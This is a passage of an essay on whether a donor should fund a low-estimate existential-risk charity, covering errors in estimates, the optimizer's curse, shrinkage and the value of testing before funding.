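The 1% also has to be the chance of a particular kind of error. Rough estimates of a charity's effect surely go wrong more often than one time in 100, but most mistakes would change her figure by a factor of two or ten. This one has to have hidden an effect 100,000 times as large as she thought. (Such things do happen, as the missing factor of ten billion in Bostrom's famous sentence shows.)

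She can reduce the chance of error by estimating the effect again in a different way. If two independent arguments both support 10^-13, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000, so the added term shrinks to 10^-12, well below break-even.

However, these adjustments all assume that a hidden effect would be good. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that uncertainty about an argument could lower a probability as easily as raise it. They replied that they were discussing extremely low probabilities, where practically any other value is higher. The efficacy of a gift is different because it can fall below zero. If a mistake in the woman's reasoning is as likely to hide harm as benefit, the added term is

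0.01 × (½ × 10^-8 − ½ × 10^-8) = 0

and her estimate stays at about 10^-13. Ord and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why their formula doesn't forbid people to drop pencils. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, it seems just as likely that the world would end because someone didn't drop it.

There is more reason to expect a good effect from the charity than from a pencil, since the charity is at least trying to prevent extinction. With a 1% chance of error and a hidden effect of 10^-8, the gift breaks even if the donor is about 62% confident that the effect would be good. That is a modest level of confidence, but someone who thinks she is clueless about the charity's effects will deny that she can justify even that much.

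The formula also lowers high estimates, such as the charity's claim that $1,000 saves 50 lives. A donor who allows for mistakes only in the sceptic's calculation will always end up giving.

### Where low numbers come from

In the 1930s, the physicist Leo Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to take the idea of a nuclear chain reaction seriously, but Fermi called it a remote possibility. Their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi pointed out that a ten per cent chance isn't remote if it may kill you.

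In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky (2013) retells the story and rejects its obvious moral, that people should multiply small chances by large stakes. He thinks Fermi's mistake was to say ten per cent. Known physics suggested that a chain reaction should be possible, and nobody would have been expected to demonstrate one by then either way. Yudkowsky suspects that Fermi was playing the solemn doubter and made the number up. He adds that Fermi would probably have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's answer.

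The woman's 10^-13 could have a similar origin. Yudkowsky complains that people lower a probability by listing everything that has to go right and leaving out the other ways it could happen. If a critic names five steps and gives each a 30% chance, the whole chain has a 0.24% chance. But if each step could happen in two independent ways, each with a 30% chance, then each step has a 51% chance and the chain has a 3.5% chance, about 14 times as high.

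This is a good reason to check a low estimate, but it doesn't show that low estimates are usually wrong. People still tell the story about Fermi because his doubt turned out to be misplaced. To learn how often such doubts are misplaced, we would also have to count the remote possibilities that scientists dismissed and that never happened, and few people retell those.

### One weak effort and the rest of the field

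Suppose the woman's estimate is right, and giving $1,000 to this charity lowers the risk by only 10^-13. She then knows something about one organisation's plan, but much less about the whole design space, meaning all the possible ways of reducing the risk, including those nobody has thought of. Similarly, someone who tested one plant and found that it didn't cure malaria would have learned little about the next thousand plants.

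Yudkowsky's practical advice relies on the idea that better options exist. He refuses to justify work on existential risk by multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes, because he thinks planning one's life around such long shots almost never works out. If one approach has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, he expects another to have a larger chance of doing as much good. He means the chance that the whole approach succeeds, and he accepts that one donor's share of a large project will always be small.

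One advantage of the advice is that it doesn't depend on V. If one plan has a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and another, at the same cost, has a one in 1,000 chance, moving the money makes it a thousand times as effective whether eight billion lives are at stake or 10^16. But Yudkowsky says only that a better option should exist, and there may not be one. He also says he rejects any rule that would doom the planet if it really were in danger. His own rule could fail this test, because if every available plan were a long shot, people who followed the rule would do nothing about the danger.

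*Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate that Tremlett (2025) hosted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another reason to expect better designs. MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, argued there that if few people have tried to solve a problem, its expected tractability (how much progress extra work on it should bring) can hardly be very low. He reasoned that so little is known about such a problem that one should often give significant credence to its being fairly tractable. He thought this justified investing "at least enough to find out".

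The calculation is similar to the formula above. Suppose the woman gives an untried approach a 95% chance of achieving nothing and a 5% chance of lowering the risk by 10^-9 per $1,000. The expected reduction is 5 × 10^-11 per $1,000, twice the break-even effect. As before, the calculation holds only if she has no equal reason to fear that the approach would do harm.

MacAskill was talking about attempts to make the long-term future better if humanity survives, not about work to prevent extinction, which he expected to attract far more support from governments and the public. However, the evidence he found most persuasive came from catastrophic risks. A decade earlier, work on engineered pathogens and on AI taking control from humans had seemed nearly hopeless, with almost nowhere to work or donate, and he had been very sceptical. Research then clarified what might help, the technology became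 easier to foresee, and people founded organisations that could use the money. By 2025, he counted dozens he considered great.

This history shows that a field with few opportunities can gain many. It is weaker evidence that the risk has fallen, since an organisation can hire good people and publish good research without making extinction any less likely. The examples are also a biased sample, because people usually cite the neglected areas that later flourished. And if MacAskill is right about how much these fields have grown, they are no longer unexplored, so ignorance is a weaker reason for optimism about them than it was in 2010.

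Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, drew a different conclusion from similar ignorance. He argued that improving the long-term future is much less tractable than reducing existential risk, partly because there is so little evidence about what works and robust interventions are so hard to find. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a lack of evidence can make it unwise to spend $100 million on a plan but sensible to spend $1 million finding out whether the plan is any good.

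### Picking the best of a hundred guesses

Even if excellent designs exist, donors still have to recognise them. Suppose 100 designs are competing for money, and the effect of each is the number of lives that $1,000 spent on it would save. The true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about half the designs do harm. An evaluator estimates each effect, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 3.

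The estimates vary much more than the designs do, because they combine true differences with errors. Their standard deviation is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the middle, so the highest estimate is about 7.9 lives. Only a tenth of the variation in the estimates (1² out of 1² + 3²) comes from real differences between designs, so the true effect of the design with the highest estimate is about 0.8 lives on average.

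So searching for better designs helps, even though a donor who chose one at random would save nobody in expectation. Funding the top-scoring design would save, in expectation, four times as many people as giving to the health charity. That is only a tenth of what the evaluator predicted and about a third of what the best of the 100 designs would achieve, and there would still be about a one in five chance that the chosen design did harm.

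Smith and Winkler (2006) named this disappointment in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Each estimate in the example is as likely to be too low as too high, but the design with the highest estimate often ranks first partly because its value was overestimated. In their simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is then 0.85 on average.

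The effect is smaller when the options really differ, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a correction, they explained that a mistake in their simulation had made some of the disappointments too small (Smith and Winkler 2007). If each of the three options is one unit better than the next, for instance, the average disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22. This is a good example of the kind of mistake Ord and colleagues had in mind.

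The table varies the number of designs and the quality of the estimates.

| Designs compared | Standard deviation of the errors | Score of the best-looking design | Its true effect, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

Choosing among ten designs with good estimates yields slightly more than choosing among 1,000 with poor ones. An evaluator could cut the error from 3 to 1 by averaging nine independent estimates of each design, so 90 evaluations covering ten designs would do as well as 1,000 evaluations covering 1,000 designs. Better estimates of all 100 designs would also reduce the chance that the winner does harm from one in five to about one in 100. People who appeal to the size of the design space are right that it may contain something good, but a donor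 may be limited by her ability to tell which designs are good.

Comparing efforts against extinction with ordinary charities makes the problem worse, because estimates for the extinction efforts are less accurate. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice among 15 well-studied projects and 15 speculative ones. The true effects had the same average and spread in both groups, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for the speculative projects. A donor who picked the highest estimate chose a speculative project 93% of the time. She would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative group.

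The usual remedy is shrinkage, which in titotal's simulation meant multiplying the well-studied estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. This worked better for the donor than any of the simpler strategies, but titotal admits that nobody can observe the true spread of the projects or the errors in practice. GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse. It relies on close scrutiny and on discounts for particular weaknesses, such as multiplying the estimated benefit of deworming children by 0.13 because it rests largely on follow-ups to a single experiment.

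The simulation doesn't settle whether speculative projects deserve money, because it assumes that their true effects are no more varied than those of well-studied projects. The right discount depends on how the spread of the errors compares with the spread of the true effects. If the speculative projects' true effects were four times as varied, like their errors, they would need no heavier discount than the others, and the best of them would be worth about four times as much as the best well-studied project. Defenders of work against extinction believe something like this, since they think a few of their projects might matter enormously. A sceptic who thinks that all such projects fail for the same reason, such as the impossibility of predicting a catastrophe nobody has seen, should expect the true effects to be tightly bunched and a search to find almost nothing.

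### Paying to find out

Sometimes a donor can test an effort before she funds it. Suppose giving $1,000 to such an effort is equally likely to save eight lives or cause eight deaths. The expected value is zero, so without more information the woman should give to the health charity and save 0.2 lives.

Now suppose that a test can show whether the charity does good or harm, and that it is right 60% of the time. A favourable result raises the chance that the charity does good to 60%, which makes the gift worth 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 8, or 1.6 lives. After an unfavourable result, the gift would cost 1.6 lives, so she gives to the health charity. Each result is equally likely, and if she plans to follow the test, she can expect to save

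½ × 1.6 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.9 lives

Being able to test first raises the value of her choice from 0.2 lives to 0.9, even though the test is wrong two times in five and the charity is no better than before. The difference of 0.7 lives is the value of the information. If she had to pay for the test out of her $1,000, and the effect of her donation shrank in proportion to the money left, she could spend up to about $780 on the test and still do as well as by giving the full $1,000 to the health charity.

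Information has this kind of value only if it can change what she does. A test that is right 51.25% of the time is useless to her, because even a favourable result would leave the charity worth just 0.2 lives. A perfect test would raise the number of lives she can expect to save to 4.1. A test is also worthless to a donor who will fund the charity whatever the result, as someone might who thinks the stakes are so vast that any chance of success justifies the donation.

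It is harder to say where the 60% would come from. A tester would need about 100 comparable questions to tell someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is guessing, compared with 6,400 for someone who is right 51.25% of the time. But the questions would need known answers, and nobody knows which past projects lowered the risk of extinction.

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* says that directly estimating how much catastrophic risk a project removes is probably too complicated. People can usually test only an intermediate step. The post notes that most such projects have small samples and that few organisations have used random assignment. It suggests that a fellowship programme could compare the applicants it only just accepted with those it only just rejected. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a later difference in their careers would show the fellowship's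 effect.

A comparison of this sort could show the woman whether the programme produces more researchers, but not whether more researchers make extinction less likely. If she thinks their work is as likely to increase the danger as to reduce it, even a perfect study of the fellowship won't help her. It would help if she mainly doubted that the programme achieved anything at all. Tests are therefore a better answer to premise 1 than to premise 2.

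### Which effort the replies support

The first reply, that her low estimate may be wrong, applies to other charities as well as the one that asked for the $1,000. If she allows a 1% chance that she has badly underestimated this charity, she should consider the same chance for its competitors and for the health charity, whose effects on the distant future she has also guessed. The reply favours this charity only if she has reason to think she is more likely to have underestimated it than the others. A mechanism that she left out of her calculation would be such a reason.

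The reply about better designs may even count against the charity. If other approaches are likely to be more effective, that is a reason to send the money elsewhere. The reply also shares a fault that Karnofsky found in appeals to large stakes, which is that it would sound equally convincing whatever the charity had done so far. An organisation that had failed for 20 years could still truthfully say that some approaches were untried.

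The charity can answer this objection if the search is its work. Suppose a $10 million research programme has a 1% chance of finding a way to reduce the risk by 10^-10 for every $1,000 spent. Each $1,000 spent on that method would save an expected 0.8 people now alive, 0.6 more than the health charity saves. If donors then moved $1 billion to the new method, the discovery would save an expected 600,000 extra lives. With a 1% chance of success, the expected gain from the research is 6,000 lives, or 0.6 for each $1,000 spent on it, three times what the health charity achieves.

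The programme's value depends largely on how much money donors move afterwards. If they moved only $100 million, each $1,000 of research would be worth 0.06 lives and the health charity would be the better choice. The two would be equally good at about $330 million. The example also leaves out the possibility that the research itself does harm.

Before the woman gives $1,000 because of this reply, she could ask the charity what it plans to try, what result would lead it to give up the idea, and who would use the answer. If the charity will continue with the same plan whatever it learns, she would be funding that plan, and her original estimate of 10^-13 still applies.
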